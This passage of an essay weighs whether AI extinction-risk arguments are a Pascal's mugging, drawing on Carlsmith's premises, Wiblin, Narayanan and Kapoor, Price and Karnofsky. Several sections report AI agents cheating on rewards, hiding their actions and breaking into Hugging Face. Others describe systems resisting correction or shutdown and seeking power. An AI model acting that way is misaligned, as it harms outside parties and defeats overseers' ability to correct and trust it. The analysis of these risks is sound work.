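The sceptic's whole calculation might also be wrong. If there is a one in a thousand chance of that, and the risk would then be 1%, the total risk is about one in 100,000, ten thousand times the original estimate. A mugger could make the same argument by asking his victim to allow a one in a thousand chance of being wrong about wizards. But the 1% figure for AI is the lower-quartile estimate from a large group of researchers, and the mugger has no comparable source.

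The other weakness is that the reply assumes the stated numbers are meaningful. People can measure how common red hair is by counting, but they can't do that for AI catastrophes. Brennan shows that 1% is an ordinary size for a probability, but offers the figure only in answer to a demand for a number and gives no calculation for it. Shendruk complains that Hubinger's 10% "sounds scientific" but has no data behind it. Some of the Nordic researchers in the Svenska Dagbladet poll thought that too little is known to make an estimate.

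Agreement between estimates doesn't settle this, because people who read one another's numbers may repeat them. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 language models from 33 developers answered AI Impacts' survey question. The median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of answers lay between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower spread than among human experts. The models learned from human writing that very likely included reports of the surveys, so their answers add little evidence about the risk.

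The claim that nobody can know the odds of AI catastrophe is as much a reason to distrust an estimate of one in a billion as an estimate of 10%. Anyone who makes it needs a further argument to show that the odds are as low as those Pascal gave the mugger.

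## Does the risk of catastrophe matter, or the chance of averting it?

Thornley (2026), in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, argued that whether someone is being mugged depends on how much their donation or change of career would lower the risk of an AI catastrophe, so a high estimate of that risk, such as 10%, isn't enough to show that they aren't being mugged.

### God's coin

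Thornley imagines that God will flip a coin at the end of time, sending everyone to heaven if it lands heads and to hell if it lands tails. In a dark alley, a stranger offers to make the coin land heads in exchange for your wallet. You think there is one chance in a "bajillion" that he is telling the truth, but he reminds you that the fate of ten bajillion people depends on the flip. When you object that this sounds like a Pascal's mugging, he replies that it can't be one, because the probability of everyone going to hell is 50%.

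Few people would hand over the wallet after hearing that. Suppose a bajillion is 10^20. Paying makes a difference only if the stranger is honest and the coin would otherwise have landed tails:

10^-20 × 0.5 = 5 × 10^-21

If God had weighted the coin to land tails 99% of the time, the chance of making the difference would only double. It would still be tiny, because its twenty zeros come from doubt about the stranger, which no fact about the coin can reduce.

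Thornley also thinks it is wrong to call AI safety a Pascal's mugging, because one person's chance of averting disaster is high enough. The outcome is still open, he writes, and his readers are at most about four acquaintances away from presidents and the heads of AI companies. He gives no figure for the chance, and almost any chance is higher than one in a bajillion. If each person in a chain of four had a 1 in 20 chance of persuading the next, the message would have a 1 in 160,000 chance of getting through. With a 1 in 100 chance at each step, that falls to 1 in 100 million. In both cases, the last person would still have to change the outcome.

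One reader called the post a straw man, saying that everyone he knew who declined to fund AI safety did so because they doubted they could improve the outcome. Thornley replied that this was the right thing to doubt. A reader of *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* had raised the same worry with Lewis, whose examples of asteroids and engine failures mostly concern how likely a disaster is.

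### When a government is deciding

Another participant in the discussion defended the people who cite high estimates. In his experience, they are usually answering someone who accepts that strong measures would work but suspects the danger is too unlikely to justify them. When the question is what the United States or the world should do, he argued, a high baseline risk is enough to answer that doubt. The participants ended up agreeing that governments could probably do a lot about a high risk, but that one can't assume an individual could.

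Brennan's essay for Thing of Things fits this defence. It argues for regulating a technology that might have a 1% chance of killing everyone, so the size of the risk bears directly on its conclusion. A law that cut a 10% risk by a tenth would lower it by one percentage point, saving an expected 80 million of the eight billion people now alive. If the risk were 1%, the same proportional cut would save an expected eight million.

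A law might not achieve that, since a government can license its own companies more easily than foreign ones. The participant who defended the high estimates believed society could greatly reduce the risk, but did not think the evidence made this certain. A citizen who spends a year lobbying for the law can't take credit for all 80 million lives either, only for however much the lobbying raises the chance that the law passes.

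### Many wallets

A third reply came from a commenter who agreed with Thornley but thought he had left out an important point. In the commenter's example, the stranger's offer is one of a great many. Each wallet handed over raises the chance of heaven by a minute amount, and all the wallets together make heaven certain. Someone who refuses each request because its effect is too small refuses all of them, and everyone goes to hell. The commenter concluded that a worry about being mugged must be mistaken if it leads to this outcome. Pilots already take the precautions Lewis describes, though each one reduces the chance of a crash by only a minute amount.

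The reply works only if individual contributions add up. In Thornley's original story they don't, because if the stranger is lying, handing over more wallets achieves nothing. An individual's chance of averting catastrophe can be small because many people share the work or because the work itself is unlikely to succeed, and adding more people helps only in the first case.

The commenter also conceded that humanity's decision to assign one more person to AI safety differs from that person's own decision, because no individual controls what the others do. But he thought that 10,000 altruists would all prefer a world in which they all worked on the problem to one in which none of them did.

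### Wiblin's team of five

To show that AI safety researchers were not relying on infinitesimal chances, Wiblin (2015), in *Saying 'AI safety research is a Pascal's Mugging' isn't a strong response*, set out what one of them might believe:

1. There is a 10% chance that humanity creates a superintelligence within the next 100 years.
2. There is a 30% chance that people can solve the safety problem if they work on it harder and earlier.
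3. Five suitable people who start now and continue for their whole careers would raise the odds of solving it by 1% of that 30%, or 0.3 percentage points.
4. The team therefore has a 10% × 0.3% = 0.03% chance of making such an AI significantly more aligned with human values.
5. Each member's share is a fifth of that, 0.006%, or 60 in a million.

If failing to solve the problem would kill everyone, a 60-in-a-million chance of solving it would save an expected 480,000 of the people now alive. Wiblin left the stakes out of his calculation because the case he was describing did not depend on their being enormous. He compared the work to basic science or an outsider's political campaign.

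The third step is the hardest to defend. Wiblin checked it by noting that five people would add 20% to the effort then being made, which implies a field of about 25 people. This shows that a 1% relative gain is small compared with the increase in effort, but it gives no reason to think that the first 25 people were achieving anything.

His inputs are also out of date. A later model on the Effective Altruism Forum assumes a field of 350, to which five newcomers would add only 1.4%. With the same ratio of effort to success, each newcomer's chance would be about 4 in a million. But someone who now considers superintelligence this century nearly certain would raise the 10% in the first step to close to 100%, which brings the figure back to about 40 in a million.

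Wiblin had been much less optimistic three years earlier. In *If elections aren't a Pascal's mugging, existential risk shouldn't be either* (2012), he put the chance that one volunteer swings a US presidential election between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million. He guessed that a talented person who devoted a lifetime to averting a global catastrophe had a chance only ten to a hundred times lower, or between 1 in 1 million and 1 in 1 billion. At the lower end, that lifetime of work would save only eight people now living, in expectation.

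At the end of the 2015 post, Wiblin wrote that the problem might not need solving, or might be fairly easy, a close call, or almost impossible. Extra work matters most if the problem is a close call, but the baseline risk is highest if it is almost impossible. A forecaster who gives a 99% chance of doom because the problem looks almost impossible therefore offers a weaker case for joining the field than one who gives 20% and expects a close call.

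### Fifty in a million

A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum built the model with 350 workers and two others to estimate what one more professional achieves. The 350-worker model measures this in "microdooms", each a reduction of one in a million in the probability of existential catastrophe. The contributor called the models extremely naive. All three assume that the risk from AI exceeds 20%.

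| Model | Assumptions | Effect of one person |
|---|---|---|
| Diminishing returns | 350 people work on safety now, and an ideal workforce of 100,000 would cut the risk by 20 percentage points | 49 in a million |
| Unequal contributions | The present 350 cut the risk by 10 points, and a tenth of them do 90% of the good | 31 in a million for the median worker, 286 for the average |
| Straight line | Growing from 350 people to 10,000 cuts the risk by 10 points | 10 in a million |

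The contributor concluded that every additional professional removes at least one microdoom, which in expectation saves 8,000 people now alive. At $5,000 a life, that would be worth $40 million.

Each result is mostly an assumed total divided among the people who share it. The second model assumes that 350 people together have an effect of ten percentage points. The first implies nearly the same, because a logarithmic curve that reaches 20 points at 100,000 people reaches about 10 points at 350. If the assumed totals were a hundred times smaller, the estimates would fall to between 0.1 and 3 in a million, and the claim of at least one microdoom each would be false for many workers.

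A commenter on *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* used the same division, dividing a group's chance of solving a problem by the number of people working on it, to get a rough upper limit on each person's chance of making the difference. The true figure could be much lower if others would have done the same work anyway. The commenter thought it plausible, but was not sure, that the average AI safety worker's chance is still better than one in a million, because so few people have worked on the problem.

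Another forum member accepted a figure of about 50 in a million "or less" and took it as a reason not to spend a career on AI safety. The writer would not devote a lifetime to a religion for infinite bliss if the chance that it was true and that the devotion made the difference were that low, and the stakes in AI are smaller. Someone replied that people would not call it Pascalian to enter a lottery with a 1 in 20,000 chance of winning if it paid out more than it took in, and that they do not call it Pascalian to vote, fight in a war or campaign for a policy that might prevent a nuclear war.

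The writer answered that the size of the commitment matters. The writer argued that voting isn't Pascalian, because it takes little time, and neither is working on nuclear policy among other things, but devoting a whole career to it is. Someone who reasons this way wants a good chance of having achieved something by retirement, and with a 1 in 20,000 chance of success, 19,999 of every 20,000 such careers fail to change the main outcome.

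Wanting a better chance of averting catastrophe is understandable, but it is a different objection from the one to Bostrom's mugger. A chance of fifty in a million is five hundred billion times higher than the probability Pascal names in Bostrom's story, and it is worth 400,000 expected lives, counting only people alive today. The same standard would also rule out a career spent looking for one particular cure, unless the research had other benefits. Safety research may also have other benefits, if it makes today's AI systems more reliable.

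### Ten thousand people and one percentage point

Suppose that 10,000 people work on AI safety and together lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point, say from 10% to 9%. Their average contribution is one in a million:

0.01 ÷ 10,000 = 10^-6

An average risk reduction of one in a million per worker, multiplied by eight billion people, comes to 8,000 expected lives each. One in a million is also Lewis's cautious threshold for probabilities that are not Pascalian, and Lewis does not vouch for anything lower. But this figure is an average, and the figure for one additional worker depends on how the workers' contributions combine.

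| Assumption | Chance that one worker makes the difference | Expected lives, of eight billion | Effect of all 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone adds the same amount | 1 in 1 million | 8,000 | 1 point |
| Returns diminish, and this worker joins last | About 1 in 9 million | About 870 | 1 point |
| Success needs some number of workers, equally likely to be any number up to 10,000 | 1 in 1 million | 8,000 | 1 point |
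| Success needs some number of workers, and there is a 99.99% chance that the field passed it long ago | 1 in 10 billion | 0.8 | 1 point |
| There is a 99.99% chance that the work is useless | 1 in 10 billion | 0.8 | 0.0001 points |
| The work has no effect | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second row uses a logarithmic curve, on which the first hundred people do half the good. The last worker to join achieves about a ninth as much as the average worker but still saves hundreds of lives in expectation.

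Even if success requires a certain number of workers, each worker has some chance of being the one who brings the field up to that number when nobody knows what it is. That chance disappears only for a person who is confident that the field is far above or below the required size.

In the fourth and fifth rows, the individual's chance has fallen to one in ten billion, which Lewis considers reasonably Pascalian. In one case, the work is an excellent investment but the field already has enough people, so the next recruit should do something else. In the other, the work is almost certainly useless. All 10,000 people together have only a one in a million effect, and hiring more would not help.

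Most people would turn away from safety work well before that point if they compared it with other good works. Someone who gives $5,000 a year to malaria charities for forty years saves about 50 lives at $4,000 each. To match that, a safety worker needs about a 1 in 160 million chance of averting catastrophe. If everyone in the field contributes equally, the worker has that chance as long as the field's work is at least 0.6% likely to have the supposed effect. Someone who thinks the likelihood is lower should give to the charities instead, and can reach that conclusion without a theory of Pascal's mugging.

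If an effort has a one in ten billion chance of averting catastrophe, it saves 0.8 lives in expectation among the 8 billion people alive today, so an advocate can make the case for it only by counting future generations. Bostrom's lowest estimate of 10^16 future lives raises the expected number saved to a million. But if the risk is high and stays high, those future lives are less likely to exist. Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* examines this conflict.

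*The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (Tarsney, 2022) compares a $1 million grant for public health, worth about 10,000 years of healthy life, with the same grant for reducing existential risk. To make a lasting difference, the second grant has to change whether a civilisation exists a thousand years from now. Its effect then ends if a later catastrophe destroys that civilisation, or if another intelligent species would eventually have taken humanity's place, since the universe would then have contained a civilisation anyway. Tarsney finds that the existential risk grant does well in expected value, but that on some plausible assumptions its advantage depends heavily on minuscule probabilities of astronomical payoffs.

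### How far voting is a fair comparison

Defenders of AI safety work often compare it to voting. Lewis cites an estimate that one vote has a k/n chance of deciding an election with n voters, where k is between 1 and 10 and is higher in close races. With 150 million voters, the chance is between 1 in 150 million and 1 in 15 million. If electing the better candidate would be worth $100 to each of 340 million residents, a vote for that candidate is worth between about $230 and $2,300 to the country. A rule that dismissed every chance below one in a million would forbid this vote, however much the voter cared about the country.

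AI safety work resembles voting in that many people make similar contributions to a result that none of them controls. Each voter's chance of deciding an election shrinks as the electorate grows, but the number of people who benefit grows too, so the expected value of a vote stays about the same. Safety workers seem better placed than voters because there are more beneficiaries for each of them. If 10,000 of them act on behalf of eight billion people, that is 800,000 per worker.

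But a voter knows how votes are combined and what it takes to win, and can use polls and past elections to estimate how close the race will be. Nobody knows how much safety research would be enough, or whether any amount would. A commenter on *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* pointed out that engineers learned to prevent plane crashes by studying many of them, and that humanity can't learn to prevent its own extinction that way. AI safety has no counterpart to the k/n formula, so the one in a million in the example above is only as reliable as the assumed one percentage point.

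A ballot also moves the count in a known direction, even if the voter has misjudged the candidate, whereas safety research might speed up the development of dangerous systems. One reader of Thornley's post observed that most people in the field think some respected projects raise the risk, though they disagree about which. If 60% of the work helped and 40% did equal harm, the average contribution would drop from one in a million to one in five million.

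Another of Thornley's readers thought cancer research was a poor comparison for similar reasons. Cancer researchers produce several advances every year that reduce deaths and disability, so someone who joins them can see that the field as a whole succeeds. The reader wrote that in AI safety it is harder both to make a difference and to know whether one has.

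## Does the case rest on evidence or on speculation?

Critics of the case for reducing AI risk often accept that its probabilities are larger than the mugger's, but say that they are just as unsupported by evidence. An airline that puts the chance of an engine failure on its next flight at one in 100,000 can base that figure on millions of hours of flying. Someone who gives the same odds to a stranger's story about magic powers has no evidence for the figure, and could just as reasonably have said one in a billion.

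### Where a small probability can come from

Four kinds of support can make a small probability more than a guess:

- **Observed frequencies.** The event, or something very like it, has happened often enough to count.
- **A tested mechanism.** People understand how the event would come about, and have checked that understanding against experiments.
- **Warning signs that could have failed to appear.** A theory of danger predicts something before the disaster, and people then look to see whether it happens.
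- **Independent agreement.** People who reason separately, from different starting points, reach similar answers. Ten people who repeat one person's guess add nothing to it.

Scientists can estimate the odds of an asteroid impact large enough to wreck civilisation, even though nobody has observed one. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) explain in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that scientists have recorded thousands of small impacts and know how impact energy relates to frequency, so they can extend that relationship to larger impacts. Data from nuclear weapons tests help them work out how large an impact would have to be to throw up enough dust to darken the sky and ruin farming worldwide.

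The physicists who began work on the atomic bomb could not estimate its risks from past explosions, because there had been none. In 1942 they worried that the heat might start a nuclear reaction that would spread through the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others calculated whether such a reaction could release energy faster than the air would carry it away, and found that it could not. This calculation was based on physics and could have given the opposite result. The first test went ahead in 1945.

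The mugger's only evidence is his promise. A liar and a real wizard would make the same promise, so it does little to show which he is.

### Three ways to defend a number

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor think estimates of extinction from AI are closer to the mugger's claim than to the asteroid curve. They write that if they announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, people would ask for their evidence. They identify three ways a forecaster could try to convince a sceptic, and argue that all three fail for AI.

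Induction relies on past cases. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. Using different data might change the estimate by 20%, which is close enough for selling insurance. Political events are harder to estimate this way. When people wondered whether Greece would leave the euro, they could compare a Greek exit with failed negotiations, withdrawals from treaties or forced changes of currency. For AI, people have suggested comparisons with animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people. None of these comparisons helps anyone judge whether engineers will build a superintelligent machine or lose control of it.

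Deduction relies on a model of how the world works. In one of Arthur Conan Doyle's stories, Sherlock Holmes puts his chance of catching a suspect at exactly two-thirds. He has worked out that the man is hunting for a jewel hidden in one of six plaster busts, so the only uncertainty is which one. Nobody has a model like that for AI. Some researchers have estimated how much computing a human-level system would need by assuming that it would match the human brain, but those estimates don't address loss of control.

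The remaining source of estimates is subjective judgment. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters spent months trying to change one another's minds. The experts' median estimate for extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, and the middle half of their answers ran from 0.25% to 12%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%, and a quarter of them gave estimates too small to see on the published graph. Few people changed their minds. Narayanan and Kapoor read the written explanations and found speculation of the sort anyone might offer, such as an AI that cools the planet because computers run faster in the cold.

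They argue that a track record can't show whose judgment to trust about very rare events. Suppose two forecasters both know the true probability of every event, but one always reports it and the other never reports anything below 1%. If the probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first forecaster is better using one common scoring rule, and about a trillion using another.

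They go too far in concluding that nobody could detect a forecaster who regularly exaggerates rare risks. Their calculation averages scores over all events, and the two forecasters agree on 99% of those. Someone could instead look only at events the forecaster gave a 1% chance. If the true odds were one in a million, 300 such events would probably expose the error, because the forecast implies about three would happen and almost certainly none would. They also object that skill at forecasting rare bank failures or earthquakes would be weak evidence of skill at forecasting the end of humanity, and that objection still holds.

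They also suspect that the estimates are too high. Like Brennan, they point to self-selection, and they add that people in the AI safety community may give a high number to show commitment. The scoring rules may also push estimates up, since one of them imposes an infinite penalty on a forecaster who assigns zero probability to something that then happens. A forecaster torn between 1% and one in a million therefore has a reason to lean towards the higher figure. This last point is weaker than it looks, because someone who finds the two figures equally believable should give their average, about 0.5%, which is the correct number to use in a decision.

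The essay compares appeals to all possible future lives with Pascal's wager. Even if only people now alive count, a 1% risk would justify drastic measures such as halting AI development, so a government needs to know what the 1% estimate is based on. Narayanan and Kapoor think a state shouldn't restrict people's freedom based on a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject. They accept that forecasts may help companies and private decision-makers, a group that would include the donors who first prompted Karnofsky's complaint.

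They advise choosing policies that would do good even if the risk were negligible, and rejecting restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase existential risk. One reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how anyone can know that restrictions would raise it.

Another reader questioned whether the baseline risk means anything for AI. An astronomer can estimate the danger from asteroids as if humans did nothing, but there would be no AI without humans, and companies make their systems more controllable anyway because customers want products that follow instructions. Nobody can say exactly what "nothing further is done" would look like, which is a good reason to distrust comparisons between different people's risk estimates. Someone can still ask whether a particular law would make disaster more or less likely.

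### Complaints from 2026

In September 2026, Homeland Security Newswire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* argued that "existential framing distorts the arithmetic". Once a calculation includes extinction, almost any sacrifice to prevent it looks acceptable, although the severity of an outcome is little evidence of how likely it is. This criticism is fair for calculations that use 10^52 lives, but less so for those that count eight billion, where the probability still matters a great deal.

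As an example of an extraordinary claim, the writer cites a warning from Anthropic's Dario Amodei that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents might take over much of the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers under one controller. Most people can't check such a claim, so the writer thinks the experts who make it should give them strong evidence.

The article presents the bomb physicists of 1942 as a model of discipline. But those physicists wanted to build the bomb, and they themselves calculated whether it would ignite the atmosphere. They went ahead after finding that it would not. If AI companies followed their example, they would have to show that their systems were safe before building them. So the 1942 case does not support the idea that only those who issue warnings have to prove anything.

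Two writers in the Breakthrough Journal object that people have "extrapolated far beyond the contexts" in which anyone saw AI agents misbehave. The writers, who have spent much of their careers disputing predictions of environmental doom, say they have no special knowledge of AI. In their account, the agents that attacked Hugging Face had learned to cheat during training because undetected cheating earned rewards. They say OpenAI then gave the agents impossible tasks and almost unlimited computing power, confined them badly, and switched off safeguards that it uses in its products. According to the writers, every well-known incident involved models in settings designed to test their limits.

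That is a reasonable warning about how far to generalise. However, the agents targeted a real company outside the test, so the incident can't be dismissed as part of the test.

Other critics doubt that the people giving the estimates know enough about the world outside computing. The columnist at Talking Points Memo complained that most people at AI companies who predict doom know very little about the fields where they imagine the disaster starting. He found it more useful to think about a rogue system that seizes the Pacific Northwest's electricity grid and locks everyone else out. The Effective Altruism Forum post *beware of non evidence based argumentation* similarly argues that predictions that human-level AI will arrive soon rely on stories and improvised models.

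### Carlsmith's six premises

A critic given only a figure such as "10%" can dispute only the number. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, tried to fix this by breaking one route to disaster into six claims about the years up to 2070 and estimating how likely each was if the earlier ones were true.

| Claim | Credence | A reason it might be false |
|---|---|---|
| People can afford to build AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, make plans, and understand how gaining power would help those plans | 65% | AI progress may be slower than he expects |
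| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | Collections of narrow tools may do the same jobs |
| Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than flawed ones that still look worth using | 40% | Training against visible bad behaviour may work well, and testing may catch much of the rest |
| Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Smaller incidents may come first and prompt people to act |
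| This grows until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | People may contain the damage |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | The AI systems might create a good future |

Multiplied together, the six credences come to about 5%. Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10% in May 2022.

He treats his numbers as subjective estimates. When he tried low and high values for each claim, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. He admits that his central estimate moves between 1% and 10% with his mood, and that most of the people he talks to about the subject are friends and colleagues who already worry about it. He also feels that detailed visions of the future usually turn out wrong. But a catastrophe could happen even if some of the claims are false, so the product of their probabilities is a lower bound on his estimate of the risk.

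Dividing the argument into steps adds no evidence, since multiplying six guesses only produces another guess, but it shows where people disagree. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell has called the idea of AI destroying humanity "very unlikely and speculative" because she doesn't believe a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values. She therefore rejects the claim that safe systems are much harder to build. The Talking Points Memo columnist begins to doubt the argument at a later step, the one from misbehaving agents to extinction.

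*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) lays out the chain of reasoning behind the expectation that AI systems will seek power. It is hard to specify exactly what we want, as in the story of King Midas, whose wish turned his food to gold. Many different goals would give a system reasons to keep running and acquire resources, a pattern called instrumental convergence, so it may resist when people try to correct it or switch it off. In the usual version, the system also improves its own intelligence until nobody can outwit it. Carlsmith relies less on this last step than some writers do, so finding runaway self-improvement far-fetched is not enough to reject his argument.

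### The O-rings

Huw Price, a philosopher who helped run Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, thinks rough judgments must sometimes be good enough. In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), he argues that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it.

His main example is the space shuttle Challenger. The day before its launch in January 1986, engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the rubber seals in the booster rockets, warned that freezing weather could make the seals fail. They argued for hours, and at first their managers agreed to recommend a delay. NASA officials objected, and one asked whether they should wait until April. The managers gave in, and Challenger exploded after launch, killing its crew of seven.

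The engineers had no large trials of shuttle launches in the cold, and estimates of the shuttle's overall risk varied enormously. NASA's managers told the investigating commission that they aimed for one catastrophic failure in 100,000 flights, while engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman questioned thought the risk was about one in 100. This thousandfold disagreement, comparable to the spread among AI forecasters, was a poor reason to assume that the lower figure was right. Shuttles were lost on two of the program's 135 flights.

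Price concedes that the engineers' expertise was unusually clear, because they had worked on the parts they were worried about. Their warning also differs from warnings about AI because it identified a specific mechanism, which anyone can test by chilling a rubber seal. And waiting for a warmer day would have meant giving up far less than halting the development of AI would. The example shows that a decision can't always wait for good statistics, but not that a warning about a machine nobody has built yet deserves as much trust as one about a cold seal.

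Price considers the objection that his rule invites Pascal's mugging, since someone could block any activity by describing a big enough disaster. He thinks the objection is reasonable but irrelevant to AI, because the probabilities experts give are "very far from tiny". Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that those probabilities are themselves in dispute.

The two sides also disagree about who bears the burden of proof. Price thinks it falls more heavily on anyone who wants to dismiss the danger, because wrongly ignoring it would do so much harm. Narayanan and Kapoor place it on anyone who wants to restrict AI. These positions are easier to reconcile than they sound, because it takes less evidence to justify investigating a danger than to justify banning something. Hospitals, for example, test many people for heart attacks who turn out not to have had one. Someone could accept Price's low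 bar for research and monitoring and still demand much more evidence before closing a laboratory.

### What people have now observed

Carlsmith wrote before anyone had built the AI agents of 2026, so his claims can be checked against what has happened since.

There is now good observational evidence that AI systems keep becoming more capable. In an exchange with the psychologist Steven Pinker in autumn 2026, Alexander recalled that sceptics had mocked earlier models for failing to work out how many trophies are on a table after someone adds one to the two already there. In 2022 he had predicted that larger models would overcome such failures, which Pinker doubted, and the next model could do the sum. This was a real test because the improvement might not have appeared. Alexander also cites research in which a single general factor explains about 80% of the variation in AI models' scores on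 different tests. He accepts that progress will level off eventually, but sees no good argument that it will do so just below human ability.

Pinker objects that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. Better test scores do not refute the second point. A system that can design an experiment still has to wait for the result, which could slow an attempt to seize power.

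The claim about incentives needs little further argument, since several companies are spending enormous sums to build agents and sell them.

The evidence is mixed on whether safe systems are much harder to build than flawed ones that look useful. The Breakthrough Journal's writers attribute the Hugging Face attack to training that rewarded undetected cheating, and they offer this as evidence that the agents had no will of their own. But Carlsmith's argument doesn't require AI systems to be conscious or to have a will. It requires systems that plan in pursuit of objectives their makers did not intend. He expects such systems partly because developers select for behaviour they can measure without directly controlling the objectives behind it, and rewarded cheating that goes undetected is an example of this. On the other hand, the writers say there is no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment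 in released products with reasonable safeguards, and Carlsmith's claim is about systems that people would actually use.

No misbehaving AI agent has caused anything close to $1 trillion of damage, which Carlsmith compares to six Hurricane Katrinas. But agents have broken rules, hidden what they were doing and broken into outside computers. A disaster might involve the same kinds of action on a far larger scale.

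Nobody has observed a lasting loss of human control, and nobody could observe extinction and report it. The incidents of 2026 can't be used to estimate the frequency of catastrophes in the way that scientists use small asteroids to estimate the frequency of large ones. Nobody knows of a rule that relates minor AI incidents to catastrophic ones, and, unlike with asteroids, alarm over one incident may make later ones rarer. Carlsmith expects warning signs to prompt recalls, laws and perhaps international bans, and thinks it plausible that people will contain a series of increasingly serious failures. He points out that people have already held back from human cloning and cut back on nuclear power. Amodei's call for the industry to "pace the frontier" is a small sign of such a reaction.

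The Breakthrough Journal's writers find the evidence for extinction especially weak. They describe a 2025 study by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, which ruled out extinction by nuclear war because there are too few usable warheads. The study found it plausible that an AI could cause extinction by deliberately overheating the planet, because it might secretly produce huge amounts of powerful greenhouse gases. The writers ask why an AI that could secretly take over so much industry could not also make more warheads. They add that a nuclear war that killed hundreds of millions would be bad enough. An argument based on that danger doesn't need astronomical stakes.

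Updating Carlsmith's estimate shows how much the observations matter. If the claims about capability and incentives are now certain and his other credences stay the same, the estimate rises from 5% to about 10%. If someone also thinks that incidents like those of 2026 are twice as likely when safe systems are hard to build as when they are easy to build, the credence that they are hard to build rises from 40% to about 57%, and the total estimate to about 14%. The rest of the estimate depends on judgments about damage and control for which there are no past cases.

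### Three tests from a physicist

A similar question arose in physics around 2000, when some people worried that a particle collider might create a form of matter called a killer strangelet, which would set off a runaway reaction and destroy the Earth. Adrian Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, criticized the safety assessments, and in *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures* (2026) he recalls that colleagues resisted his criticism. An upper limit of 2 × 10^-5 on the chance of destroying the Earth still allows for an expected 100,000 deaths among people now alive, or very roughly 10^13 if future people count too.

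Kent doesn't think that every such hypothesis deserves action, because there would be no end to them. Before anyone is swayed by large expected losses, he wants at least three things:

- a lower bound on the probability
- an upper bound on the impact
- a survey of other hypotheses whose probability multiplied by impact is as large or larger.

He proposes these tests while arguing for research into physics beyond quantum theory, which he thinks might one day make AI far more powerful. He puts the chance of one version of this happening in the medium term at only 1%, and admits that he can't yet answer all the questions his tests raise.

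The mugger fails every test. His listener has no reason to think the probability is above any particular figure, the mugger can always increase the promised reward, and any passer-by might have secret powers too. The case for reducing AI risk passes the test on impact if it counts only the eight billion people now alive. The rival risks, which include nuclear war and engineered pandemics, are few enough to compare one by one.

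The lower bound on the probability is much harder to supply. Carlsmith's low-end figure of 1% comes from his own pessimistic and optimistic guesses, so a sceptic need not accept it. But his premises show how sure she would have to be to go much lower. If she accepts the claims about capability and incentives but gives each of the next three only a one in ten chance, the risk is about one in a thousand. If she gives each a one in a hundred chance, it is about one in a million, which is Lewis's cautious threshold. To reach one in a billion this way, she has to be 99.9% sure that safe systems won't be much harder to build, just as sure that if they are, flawed ones won't do enormous damage, and just as sure that if they do, people would recover control.

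## How far should an uncertain estimate be marked down?

Carlsmith and others have made their best guesses about a danger nobody can measure, but a donor must decide how much to trust such a guess. In GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)*, published in August 2011, nine months before he criticised the Singularity Institute, Karnofsky argued against acting on a guess as it stands, even if it is as likely to be too low as too high.

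He was objecting to people who multiply several rough figures together and then fund whatever scores highest. Suppose a man can save a drowning child by ruining his $1,000 suit, and at that moment makes a wild guess that $1,000 of medical research would save two lives. If he follows this method, he leaves the child and donates the money to research. Another of his examples was the argument that charities working against human extinction must be the best on "any imaginable probability of success".

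### Combining a guess with experience

His first example was the rating site BeerAdvocate, which added ten imaginary reviews to every beer's real ones, each at the site's average score of 3.66 out of 5. A beer with three five-star reviews therefore scored 3.97, and one with a hundred scored 4.88. The imaginary reviews act as a prior, a belief about beers in general that a few enthusiastic reviews can't outweigh.

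Charities have no count of reviews, so Karnofsky used the spread of each belief instead. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, worked out the mathematics. It assumes that both the prior and the error in the estimate follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The standard deviation measures how wide the curve is (about two-thirds of cases fall within one standard deviation of the average), and the variance is its square. The adjusted value is the average of the prior and the estimate, each weighted by the inverse of its variance:

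adjusted value = (prior ÷ prior variance + estimate ÷ error variance) ÷ (1 ÷ prior variance + 1 ÷ error variance)

Suppose a donor believes that gifts of a certain size save one life on average, with a standard deviation of 10. Someone claims that a particular gift would save 1,000 lives, and the error in that estimate has a standard deviation of 100. The variances are 100 and 10,000, so the weights are 0.01 and 0.0001:

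(1 × 0.01 + 1,000 × 0.0001) ÷ (0.01 + 0.0001) = 0.11 ÷ 0.0101 ≈ 11

The donor should expect about 11 lives, not 1,000.

Bigger claims are usually less precise. If the error is as large as the claim, a claim of 10 lives should be marked down to 5.5, a claim of 100 to 2, a claim of 1,000 to 1.1, and a claim of a million to 1.0001. Beyond about 11 lives, the larger the claim, the less the donor should expect. Karnofsky used this to argue that the mugger gains nothing by raising his offer if his claim becomes less reliable at the same rate.

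The formula also shows why a common concession is less cautious than it sounds. An advocate may say that even if the estimate has a 99.99% chance of being worthless, the remaining 0.01% is enough. But 0.01% of the claimed value still grows as the claim grows, whereas the formula's adjusted value shrinks towards the prior. Karnofsky trusted the intuitions behind his formula more than the formula itself, and said he would keep them if it turned out to be flawed.

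### Thin tails and fat tails

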